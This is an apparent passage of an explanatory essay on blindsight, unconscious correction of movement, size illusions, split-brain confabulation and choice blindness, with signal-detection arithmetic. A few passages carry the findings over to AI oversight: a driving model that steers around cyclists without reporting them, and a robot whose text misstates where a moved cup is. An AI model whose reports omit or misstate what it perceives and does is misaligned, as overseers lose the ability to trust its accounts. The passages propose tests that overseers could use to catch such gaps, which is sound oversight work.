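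Some vision can survive damage to the primary visual cortex because the eye has more than one route into the brain. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) describes an older route that runs to the midbrain and descends from the visual system of fishes and frogs. As a student he studied Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex his supervisor, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed. Helen seemed completely blind, but after a week of play and treats she was reaching out to touch a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Researchers could ask people with similar damage what they saw, which they could not do with Helen.

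### Guessing and pointing

A patient, DB, had damage to his right primary visual cortex and said that he saw nothing on his left. In 1974 Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed lights there and asked him to guess where they were. His guesses matched the lights' positions only weakly when he answered by moving his eyes, but the match was very clear when he reached with a finger, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. He also guessed well above chance whether a line was horizontal or vertical and whether a figure was an X or an O.

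DB probably wasn't seeing the shapes of these figures. According to the philosopher Ian Phillips in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), DB's guesses fell to chance when Weiskrantz later tested him on figures whose lines had matching orientations. DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

The most studied patient is GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a road accident when he was eight. In a 1997 experiment that Phillips describes, a black disc flashed on GY's blind side during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. At two positions where he knew the disc might appear, he was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials but reported being aware of it on only 65 and 62 per cent. Weiskrantz found that GY could also copy the path of a target moving through his blind field with his hand while his eyes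 stayed still.

Many patients with similar damage show no such ability. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports the scores of 12 people who had to guess whether something had appeared, what shape a figure was, and the sex and emotion of a face. Their scores ranged from 44 to 55 per cent, and none differed reliably from chance.

### Walking and grasping

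TN lost his primary visual cortex on both sides at 52, after two strokes 36 days apart. He walks with a stick and needs someone to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*. But de Gelder, Tamietto and colleagues (2008) report in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* that he walked the full length of a corridor without his stick and avoided the barriers they had placed along it. It is extremely unlikely that he used echoes to detect the barriers, according to CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly*, because the experiment was silent.

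The evidence that TN cannot report what he sees comes from a test in which experimenters showed him small white spots for 0.3 seconds at each of 64 positions on a screen. He reported none of them, according to *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*. A barrier in a corridor is much larger and stays in view as he approaches, so the two tests together do not show that he can avoid an object he cannot report. The Independent's *Out of mind, out of sight* recounts that when a journalist stood silently in his path, TN stopped about a metre away and asked "Is somebody there?" In 2024 de Gelder and two colleagues published new observations of awareness in TN. They suspect that formal tests miss some of the vision that patients like him still have, according to BPS Research Digest.

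SJ, who has damage to the primary visual cortex on one side, is a closer comparison to DF. In *Grasping the non-conscious*, Whitwell, Striemer and colleagues (2011) found that SJ's grip scaled to the size of unseen objects when the patient grasped them immediately, but not after a delay. DF's grip scaling also disappeared after a delay. Another patient, MC, has damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides and to much of the ventral stream. *Grip Constancy but Not Perceptual Size Constancy Survives Lesions* reports that her estimates of an object's size changed with its distance, as the size of its retinal image does, but her grip followed its real size almost normally.

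Some visually guided movements survive less well. A 2009 study found that a patient with hemianopia steered his hand around an obstacle he said he couldn't see. Ross, Schenk and colleagues later concluded in *Avoiding unseen obstacles* that the visual routes that bypass the cortex are not enough to keep such avoidance normal.

### How much evidence counts as seeing

Signal detection theory describes how people turn uncertain evidence into an answer. The brain's response to a faint light varies from one trial to the next, and there is some activity even when no light appears. A person answers yes if the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the report criterion, which they can raise or lower. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains that the best criterion depends on the rewards for correct answers and the penalties for mistakes.

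Suppose the evidence averages 0 when there is no light and 1.5 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A cautious person says "seen" only when the evidence exceeds 2.5. That threshold is one standard deviation above the average for a light, so they report about 16 per cent of lights. They also report a light on 0.6 per cent of trials without one.

Now suppose that the light appears in one of two intervals and the person has to choose which. They pick the interval with more evidence, so the criterion of 2.5 no longer matters. The difference in evidence between the two intervals averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives

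$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.86$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This person denies seeing 84 per cent of lights but picks the right interval 86 per cent of the time, using the same source of evidence for both tasks. They still choose correctly about 83 per cent of the time on trials where the evidence stays below 2.5 in both intervals, so their success doesn't depend on the few lights they would report.

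Researchers can separate how well someone detects a stimulus from how willing they are to report it. The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the proportion of stimuli the person reports, $F$ is the proportion of blank trials on which they wrongly report one, and $z$ converts each proportion into a position on the bell curve. In the example, $d'$ is −1.0 − (−2.5), or 1.5. This equals the true distance between the two averages, even though the person hardly ever says "seen".

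### The case for cautious seeing

Phillips argues that blindsight is a weak and very abnormal form of conscious vision, which patients such as GY are reluctant to call seeing. He thinks this is the simplest explanation because it needs only one visual signal and a variable criterion for reporting it, whereas the usual account adds a second, unconscious signal.

In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) found that GY's criterion differed between the two kinds of question. It was about 1.87 from the midpoint between the noise and signal averages when he had to say whether a target had appeared, and close to 0 when he had to choose which interval contained it. With these criteria and a $d'$ of 1, he would report about 9 per cent of targets but choose the right interval 76 per cent of the time.

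The wording of instructions can also change what patients report. In a 2001 experiment that Phillips cites, Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright spot at various places in GY's blind field. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever responded, except near the centre of his gaze. When they told him to press if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the field.

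Giving patients more possible answers has a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first found the usual signs of blindsight in patient GR. When they replaced the choice between "seen" and "not seen" with a four-point scale from no experience to a clear experience, her correct answers seemed to come with vague conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, used a similar scale with patient SL. According to Phillips, some of the trials she would have called guesses involved a weak experience, and when she reported no experience, her answers were no better than chance.

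Phillips plausibly suggests that the patients may be cautious because what they experience is very unlike ordinary sight. GY has compared a moving target to a black shadow on a black background. He could tell red from blue 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent when he kept his eyes closed until after the colour had appeared. So he may have noticed how strongly something stood out when it appeared, without seeing its colour. Phillips also suggests that GY, who has taken part in this research since early adulthood, may be influenced by what the researchers expect.

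### Replies to Phillips

GY's behaviour on his good side makes general caution an unlikely explanation. In a 2011 experiment, researchers used weaker stimuli on that side so that he would do equally well on both. Michel and Lau (2021) point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that he reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, but on the blind side his high bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall on the blind side but to be less able to tell which trials he had got right.

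Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp, while someone who cannot see shapes can read it from the colour. If GY's experiences on the two sides of his visual field are just as different, he might well use a different criterion for each. Michel and Lau object that GY also reports awareness of some stimuli in the blind field and not others, even when he does equally well on both. They think it is ad hoc to explain this by supposing an unacknowledged experience that differs each time.

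They also interpret SL's results differently. She was at chance on four of five tasks but reported awareness on more than half of the trials, so her awareness did not give her the information the tasks required. She usually reported no experience when there was no stimulus, so her reports were not random. She may often have known that something was there without knowing what it was, and an experience like that could not explain how a patient identifies the direction of a line.

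The most technical reply comes from Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), who measured GY's sensitivity separately from his criterion. Choosing between two intervals gives a person two samples of evidence, so in theory $d'$ should be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as it is for yes-or-no answers. This held for healthy people, but with stationary targets in his blind field, GY did better on the two-interval task than the rule predicts. A cautious but steady criterion cannot produce this result. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage on one side. The gap disappeared when they showed the monkeys faint stimuli on the undamaged side.

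But a criterion that varies from trial to trial could produce this difference. If the criterion in the worked example varied with a standard deviation of 1, the yes-or-no answers would give a $d'$ of only 1.06, although the evidence had not changed. The two-interval choice would be unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested this explanation themselves in 2001 and found that GY's answers depended on his previous ones in a way that fits it. With moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks once they allowed for the $\sqrt{2}$.

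Phillips thinks GY's criterion is unstable for stationary things because GY never relies on seeing them in his blind field and so has had no practice. Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence he relies on seeing moving things there either. They propose a second, perceptual criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which a person has no experience. For example, brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, without the person seeing one. If GY's perceptual criterion is very high, he has no experience to help him keep his answers steady.

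The experiments do not settle which account is right, because the same yes-or-no answers can come from either criterion. GY's answers change when he is asked about awareness instead of seeing, which fits Phillips's view better, since wording should affect what GY is willing to say more easily than what he experiences. The betting results are harder for Phillips to explain. Both sides accept that when GY says he did not see a target, he has unreported information about it that a different question can elicit.

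### Testing a missing report

DB answered some of these forced questions in words, such as "red" or "green", so the visual information had reached his speech even though he would not say that he saw anything. A high report criterion cannot explain why DF could not say how wide a block was, because her answers were at chance even when she had to answer.

A missing report can therefore mean that the information never reached the system that produces reports, or that it did but fell short of the person's criterion for reporting it. To test for a high criterion, a researcher can keep the stimulus the same and force a choice, offer a graded scale or reward the person for saying yes. The researcher also needs blank trials, since someone who says yes to everything will report every stimulus. The researcher can conclude that the information did not reach the reporting system only if forced answers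 stay at chance while the movement still follows the same property of the same object. SJ's grip is compatible with either explanation unless forced estimates of the objects' size are also at chance. Phillips's argument does not settle this because it concerns deliberate choices, not the rapid control of movement.

The same tests apply to a model whose internal states contain information missing from its reports. Suppose a driving model steers around cyclists without mentioning them. An overseer could show it scenes with a cyclist on one side and ask which side the cyclist is on. If it answers correctly, the omission resembles GY's, and a different prompt might fix it, though probably with more false alarms. In the worked example, lowering the criterion from 2.5 to 0.75 raises the share of lights reported from 16 to 77 per cent and false alarms from 0.6 to 23 per cent. If the model's answers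 are at chance while its steering still depends on which side the cyclist is on, the omission resembles DF's, and lowering the criterion would add false alarms without making the reports more informative.

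## Healthy people correct movements without noticing

Brain damage rarely affects only one ability, which is partly why researchers still disagree about the patients DF and IG. Healthy people can also act on visual information that they do not report. Researchers can test healthy people in larger numbers and can use the same target for the report and the movement.

### A target that jumps while the eyes move

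People see little during a saccade, the quick jump their eyes make when they look from one thing to another. *Vision as oculomotor reward* describes an easy demonstration in which someone looks at one of their eyes in a mirror, then at the other, and misses most of the movement. In 1979 Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues shifted a target slightly at the start of a saccade. People could not report the shift, but they could still point to the target's new position.

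Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc published the best-known version of this experiment in 1986. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) describes it. People looked at and pointed to a target that appeared to one side. On randomly chosen trials, the target jumped nearer or farther during the saccade. The apparatus hid the hand as soon as it began to move, so people could not steer by watching it. Nobody could report a jump, but the hand's landing point shifted in the same direction and by the same distance as the target. The movement took about as long as usual, and the hand sped up and slowed down only once, with no extra movement at the end.

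According to Rossetti and colleagues, people in the 1986 experiments did not notice their own corrections, which might otherwise have revealed the jump. Chua and Enns (2005) point out that people are aware of moving a hand and can feel where it is, but are very insensitive to their own eye movements.

Sideways jumps have much the same effect. In an experiment Prablanc and Martin published in 1992, the hand began to change course about 150 milliseconds after the jump and made up roughly 90 per cent of the difference. Reaches that normally took 420 milliseconds took 65 to 80 milliseconds longer. The hand reacted just as quickly whether or not people could see it. Prablanc and Martin concluded that the brain compares the target's new position with an internal estimate of where the hand is, based on sensations from the arm, commands sent to the arm, or both. A patient with no sensation from the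 arm could still make fast corrections without seeing the hand, which suggests the commands may be enough.

A saccade usually stops about 10 per cent short of its target, so people probably mistake these small jumps for ordinary errors of the eyes. Some of the information needed to report the jump survives, however. Born (2019), in *Saccadic Suppression of Displacement Does Not Reflect a Saccade-Specific Bias*, found that people missed fewer jumps if the target vanished briefly before it reappeared in its new position. DF's reports of width, by contrast, stayed at chance even when she picked up each block straight after estimating it.

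People correct their reach even when they notice the target jump. When Komilis and colleagues moved the target later, just as the hand set off, people clearly saw it move and still made up 88 to 100 per cent of the distance. If the target moved when the hand was at top speed, they made up only 20 to 40 per cent. In another experiment, people whose reaches lasted about 210 milliseconds did not correct them at all. How much people correct seems to depend on how much time is left in the reach, whether or not they have seen the jump.

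A failure to mention a jump is also weaker evidence than a failure to answer a direct question about it. *Subconscious Visual Cues during Movement Execution Allow Correct Online Choice Reactions* reports a stricter test with brief visual cues. In one part, people had to change a movement according to the cue. In the other, they had to say what the same cues meant. Their movements could be correct even when the cues were too brief for them to report. Because the movements and spoken answers came from separate parts, the experiment doesn't show that someone who moved correctly on a particular trial would have been unable to name that cue.

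### Late reports and broken rules

People often do notice a change, but only after the hand has responded to it. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) measured this delay in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*. People reached for an object that sometimes shifted just as the hand set off. They had to correct the reach and say "Tah!" when they became aware of the shift. When the object shifted, the hand's acceleration peaked after 107 milliseconds, compared with 120 on ordinary trials, so the correction had already begun. People said "Tah!" 420 milliseconds after the shift, more than 300 milliseconds after the hand responded.

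Doing two things at once did not cause the delay, because people corrected just as quickly when they did not have to speak and spoke just as late when they did not have to reach. Producing even one syllable takes time, so people must have become aware of the shift some time before they spoke. When they spoke therefore sets only an upper limit on how long awareness takes, and the true delay could be a good deal shorter.

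People may be unable to stop a correction that starts before they are aware that the target has moved. In 2000 Pisella and colleagues had people point at targets on a touch screen. On a fifth of the trials, the target shifted by about 3.5 degrees as the hand set off. In one session people had to follow the target when it shifted, and in another they had to stop the hand immediately. Even in the second session, they followed the target on a significant number of trials, although they knew the rule and could have stated it. Pisella and colleagues called this process an "automatic pilot" and located it in the parietal cortex, which is damaged in patients with optic ataxia such as IG.

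Day and Lyon estimated how long such a lapse lasts. They asked people to point to the opposite side whenever the target moved. The hand first followed the target, starting after about 125 milliseconds, as it does when people are trying to follow it. It began to move in the correct direction at about 200 milliseconds, so the deliberate response was only about 75 milliseconds behind the automatic one.

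If someone had asked these people what they would do when the target moved, their answers would have described their intentions accurately but would not have predicted the first part of the movement. Their fault differs from DF's because they had all the information they needed to give a correct report. Rossetti and colleagues argue that dissociations of this sort concern a very elementary level of action, and the experiments support this. The automatic correction changes where a finger lands, but there is no evidence that it can determine the goal of an action.

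### A crooked movement that looks straight

A person can also give a false report about their own movement. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid their hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. People moved their hands the opposite way, so the line they saw came out straight.

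After each trial, the experimenters asked which way the hand had gone. People grossly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of the 13 also misjudged the direction. Their answers were no better in a second session, when they showed the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed, so the problem was not just difficulty putting the movement into words. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate.

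Larger distortions can also go unnoticed. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference and the multisensory integration*, the computer rotated a cursor's path from the hand's by a random angle of up to 17.5 degrees. Nobody mentioned this in an interview afterwards, but a later interview is a weak test of what people noticed at the time. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walked towards a goal in virtual reality and judged after each trial whether the path on display was their own. They accepted 96 per cent of undistorted paths and 6 per cent of those that were off by 30 degrees, switching from mostly accepting to mostly rejecting at about 15 degrees. They made more mistakes at 10 and 15 degrees when they did a second task at the same time.

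People may know more about their movements than they say. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. The computer bent the cursor's path on 79 per cent of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. After each trial, people said whether the computer had bent the path and how sure they were. They noticed 67 per cent of the deviations and wrongly reported a deviation on 17 per cent of the trials without one. They corrected their path even when they missed the deviation.

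These people were cautious about reporting a deviation, so some of the misses may reflect a high report criterion. Their confidence also contained information that their yes-or-no answers left out. When they said there had been no deviation, they were less confident on trials where the cursor had strayed farther from the straight path. They used nearly all the information behind their answers when judging their confidence, and did so about equally well whether they answered yes or no.

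People caught 67 per cent of the deviations. Pereira and colleagues calculated that someone judging only by the cursor's largest error, with the same rate of false alarms, would have caught 42 per cent, so people must have used something besides what they saw on the screen, perhaps signals from the movement itself. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such signals never reach awareness. However, the deviations were about twice as large as the largest that Fourneret and Jeannerod used, and people were asked about the cursor, not the hand.

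What people report may depend a good deal on the question they are asked. In *Feeling lucky?*, everyone in one group could use the felt position of an unseen hand when asked where it was, but only about a third also used it when rating their confidence in a reach. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants saw a straight line in front of them, and most seem to have given it too much weight relative to what they felt.

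### Does a size illusion fool the hand?

The experiments with visual illusions seemed to show a much bigger gap. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller in a ring of large circles than in a ring of small ones. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale put two such discs side by side. They asked half of the participants to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different, and asked the other half to do the reverse. Participants' choices followed the illusion, but how wide they opened their hands depended mostly on the disc's real size. Many researchers took this as evidence that everyone has an accurate dorsal system for controlling the hand, like the one Goodale and Milner attribute to DF.

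Volker Franz and colleagues objected that the two tasks were not comparable, because people compared both discs when they judged size but reached for only one. When people compare the discs directly, the illusion is about 50 per cent larger than the sum of the effects found when they compare each disc separately with a neutral one. That difference is about as large as the gap Aglioti and colleagues had found.

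Later studies asked people to show the size of one disc with finger and thumb, which introduced another difficulty. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, explain that people exaggerate when they do this. If a disc is really 1 millimetre wider, they open their fingers about 1.6 millimetres wider. An illusion that makes the disc look 1 millimetre wider should also add 1.6 millimetres to the estimate, but less than 1 millimetre to a grasp. To compare the tasks fairly, researchers divide each effect by the slope for that task:

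$$I = \frac{100\,\Delta}{b\,w}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the responses to the two displays, $b$ is the slope relating the response to real size, $w$ is the width of the disc and $I$ is the illusion as a percentage of that width.

Goodale's group suggested another reason why illusions sometimes affected the hand: the surrounding circles might act as obstacles, so that people adjusted their fingers to fit between the circles and the disc, or to go around them all. Kopiske and colleagues tested this in four laboratories with 36 people in each. Reviewers approved the methods before the team collected any data. People saw one disc at a time, with small or large circles either near it or farther away. They matched the disc's size to one in a series of circles, showed the size with their fingers and picked up the disc.

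The illusion affected the hand as much as it affected judgement. People opened their hands to 69.1 millimetres when small circles were near the disc and to 68.0 millimetres when large circles were farther away. Adjusted for the slope of 0.92, this difference is about 4 per cent of the disc's 30-millimetre size, and the effect on size matching was almost identical. The obstacle theory predicted that people would open their hands wider for large circles nearby than for small circles farther away, but they opened them less.

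Kopiske and colleagues also chose pairs of discs that looked equal but differed in width by 3.9 per cent on average. If the hand followed real size, it should have opened correspondingly wider for the larger disc. Its opening differed by only 1 per cent, which matched the difference in size that people could still see.

Judgement and grasping could show similar average effects even if they used different estimates of size. If they share one estimate, people who see a strong illusion should also show a strong effect when they grasp. The correlations between grasping and the other tasks ranged from −0.04 to 0.30, and five of the nine were reliably above zero. Because grip measurements are noisy, a shared estimate would produce low correlations, but separate estimates could also explain them.

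Whitwell and Goodale replied that only a pair of displays can test the theory. According to *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016), Whitwell and Goodale conceded that a single display affects grasping and judgement about equally, and that obstacles do not explain this. Kopiske and colleagues point out that Goodale's group had earlier used single displays to argue that the illusion does not affect grasping. They also doubt the 1998 experiment with paired displays that Whitwell and Goodale consider the best test, because its two measures of perception differ more than they should. The illusion was about 4.7 millimetres when people showed the size with their fingers but only 2.4 when they matched it by eye.

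Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, have since strengthened the case for a gap with paired displays. They tracked the eyes of 24 students and corrected for the slopes. The illusion biased the students' finger estimates of size but had no detectable effect on their grip. The students spent at least as much of their time looking at the target when estimating its size as when grasping it, contrary to critics' suggestion that people look at both discs when they judge size but only at the target when they grasp.

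But this result is puzzling if comparing the two displays merely strengthens the illusion. Each disc still had its own ring of circles, so the grip should have shown at least the smaller effect found with single displays. The study may have been too small to detect it. The reported statistics imply that the main analysis included 19 people. With that many, an effect as large and variable as the one in the four-laboratory study would reach significance only about half the time. However, the difference between grasping and estimating was significant, so a weak test of grasping does not fully explain the result.

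The evidence no longer supports the claim that the Ebbinghaus illusion does not affect grip. It may still be true that comparing two displays changes how large a disc looks without changing the grip in the same way. Testing this would take a study as large as the one that used single displays, also with methods fixed in advance.

Another well-known example has the same weakness. When a frame around a target shifts one way, the target seems to shift the other way. Bridgeman and colleagues found that this illusion affected pointing much less than judgement. Rossetti and colleagues explain that the frame has two effects on pointing, which together produce little or no error. Accurate pointing therefore did not show that the illusion had no effect on the hand's movement.

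### Eye movements without awareness

In a 2015 review, Miriam Spering and Marisa Carrasco argued that eye movements can reveal visual processing without awareness, including responses to motion that the viewer does not report. *Emotional faces guide the eyes in the absence of awareness* reports that still images can also influence eye movements without awareness. The researchers showed a faint face to one eye and a bright flickering pattern to the other, which can keep the face out of awareness for several seconds. The hidden faces influenced where people's eyes moved. The researchers checked that people were unaware of the faces with objective tests as well as by asking them, so it is less likely that people saw the faces but were too unsure to report them.

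In *Perceptual restoration fails to recover unconscious processing for smooth eye movements*, Kwon, Fahrenthold and colleagues (2022) studied people whose strokes had damaged the visual cortex. Restoring some of their perception did not bring back the smooth, automatic eye movements that normally track the motion a person perceives.

Reports of motion need not depend only on the ventral stream. *A visual illusion that influences perception and action through the dorsal pathway* (de la Malla, Brenner and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a person with extensive ventral damage on both sides of the brain who could not identify objects but could judge how fast they moved.

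### Speed and precision

The gap in Castiello's experiment comes from speed, because the report was correct but late. In the walking experiment, it seems to come from limited precision, since people readily noticed a 30-degree distortion but often missed a 10-degree one. Both may contribute when people miss target jumps, because the jump is small and happens while the eyes are moving. The large study with single displays did not support the claim that the hand is immune to the Ebbinghaus illusion.

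In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, a 2026 experiment, people solved a sliding-block puzzle, and the researchers asked them at intervals about the move they had just made. The longer the delay before the question, the less often people were aware of the move. Forgetting was probably not the only reason, because a brain signal that began about 100 milliseconds before a move was stronger when people were later aware of making it.

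An overseer can test whether a robot's text is late or imprecise by moving a cup while the robot reaches for it. Suppose the robot writes one sentence a second but adjusts its arm many times a second. If the text is only late, the next sentence should give the cup's new position. If the text is imprecise, it should mention a shift of 10 centimetres but might not mention one of 1 centimetre. If the arm follows the cup but the text still gives the old position several seconds after a large shift, neither delay nor imprecision is enough to explain the error, and the information may not be reaching the text at all.

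Another test would use the rule from Pisella's experiment and tell the robot to stop if the cup moves. A robot with something like the human automatic pilot would follow the cup briefly and then stop. If its arm kept following the cup for several seconds while it reported in text that it was stopping, a fast correction could not explain the mismatch.

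## People who explain actions whose cause they did not see

People who do not know why they did something may say so, or they may give a wrong reason. The best-known examples of wrong reasons come from split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. After the operation, a picture flashed on the left can therefore affect what the left hand does without the person being able to describe it.

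### The chicken claw and the shovel

In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a split-brain patient known as PS. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts that his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Both hemispheres could see all the cards, according to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*. When PS explained his choice, his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, could see the shovel but had not seen the snow scene.

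PS answered, "Oh, that's simple", and said that the claw went with the chicken. He added that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", in Gazzaniga's version from a caption on a Planetary Society website. The first half was correct. In the second half, PS linked the shovel to the claw, the only one of the two pictures he could talk about. People do clean sheds with shovels, so a listener unaware of the snow scene would have had no reason to doubt him. Gazzaniga attributes explanations like this to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere.

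A single trial leaves some doubt about whether PS's explanation was false. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) note in *Unifying control over the body* that either hemisphere may be able to control either hand in simple pointing tasks. If PS's left hemisphere moved his left hand to the shovel because of the claw, his explanation was true. This is less likely because a shovel goes much better with snow than with a claw. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* also describes how split-brain patients typically say they saw nothing on the left and then point to a matching item with the left hand. Showing PS the claw alone would have been a good check, because if the snow guided his left hand, he should then not have favored the shovel.

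### How split is a split brain?

Later experiments suggest that more information crosses between the hemispheres than PS's case implies. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum was gone. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare something on the left with something on the right. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they did well above chance at recognising what and where it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

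Volz and colleagues think that information could have crossed in other ways. Connections deeper in the brain survive the surgery, and patients may also learn cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up on small movements that the other produces, such as those of the eyes or face. A patient called LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted that he counted silently until a number stood out. Pinto's team did not report response times for the experiments with spoken answers, so a similar strategy is hard to rule out. Volz and colleagues also interpret the data as showing that patients could report the location of a picture across the divide but not its identity.

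Researchers from both camps agree in a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), that patients can detect and locate things across the whole visual field, even when they answer in words. When patients in the early experiments said they saw nothing, they may have meant that they could not identify or name the stimulus. GY's reports raised a similar problem, because his answer depended on what he took "see" to mean. The reviewers consider the evidence too weak to settle whether a split brain contains one conscious person or two. A later study of patient DDC, *Visual integration across fixation*, suggests that his automatic visual processing was split but his deliberate processing was unified.

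New patients have since shown the classic pattern. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. One of them, TJ, correctly said how many fingers an experimenter was holding up in all three trials on her right, but in none of the three on her left. All three patients could locate a touch on one hand using that same hand, but were at chance when they had to show the matching place on the other hand. The tests often had very few trials, and they were not independent, since Gazzaniga co-wrote the paper.

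A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum and showed no sign of disconnection in any task six years after surgery. A narrow connection can evidently be enough for someone to report what the other hemisphere receives. Engineers should therefore be careful about predicting that a model will give false reports just because a diagram shows only a thin link between its language and its actions.

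The dispute about consciousness makes little difference to how we interpret PS's answer. He did not mention the snow scene, and he probably would have if he could, because it was a more obvious reason for choosing a shovel than the one he gave.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Healthy people will sometimes explain a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across for the person to pick up. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

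People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Afterwards the experimenters explained the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed something look through the photographs for switched faces. Counting these late detections, people caught at most 26 per cent of the switches. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different, but they noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have spotted such a switch. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

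People's reasons for choosing the switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for the faces they had chosen, and they were no more likely to be unable to give one. Some explanations had to be false, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Others matched the face they had originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they chose her because she smiled. Many were too general to classify, since a remark like "she has a nice face" could apply to either photograph.

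The experiment shows that people can give a false reason without noticing, but it does not show that they had no access to the true one. Participants had misleading evidence about which face they had chosen, and some may have just described what they liked about the face in front of them. Johansson and colleagues also relied on participants to mention a switch without prompting, and have no doubt that most would have caught the switches immediately if asked to look for them.

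Choice blindness also does not concern how vision guides movement. People pointed accurately at the face they preferred, and the experiment gives no reason to think that their speech lacked the visual information that guided their pointing. But movement can affect what people later accept as their choice. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action.

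### Plausible theories of oneself

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, introduced choice blindness as a way to continue research on a much older claim from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause someone to behave that way, not by consulting a memory of the process that produced it. These explanations can still be correct. A driver who says "I stopped because the light changed" is probably right, but a passenger could have given the same explanation.

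In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

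Nisbett and Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgements with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file about a job applicant and judged, among other things, how intelligent she was and how much they liked her. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them, while observers who had not read the file predicted how much each would matter. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate about the judgements of intelligence. But the women's reports of what affected their liking for the applicant had a correlation of −0.31 with the true effects, and the observers did about as badly.

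Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's explanation shows that they are aware of what influenced them only if it is accurate and also more accurate than an outsider's.

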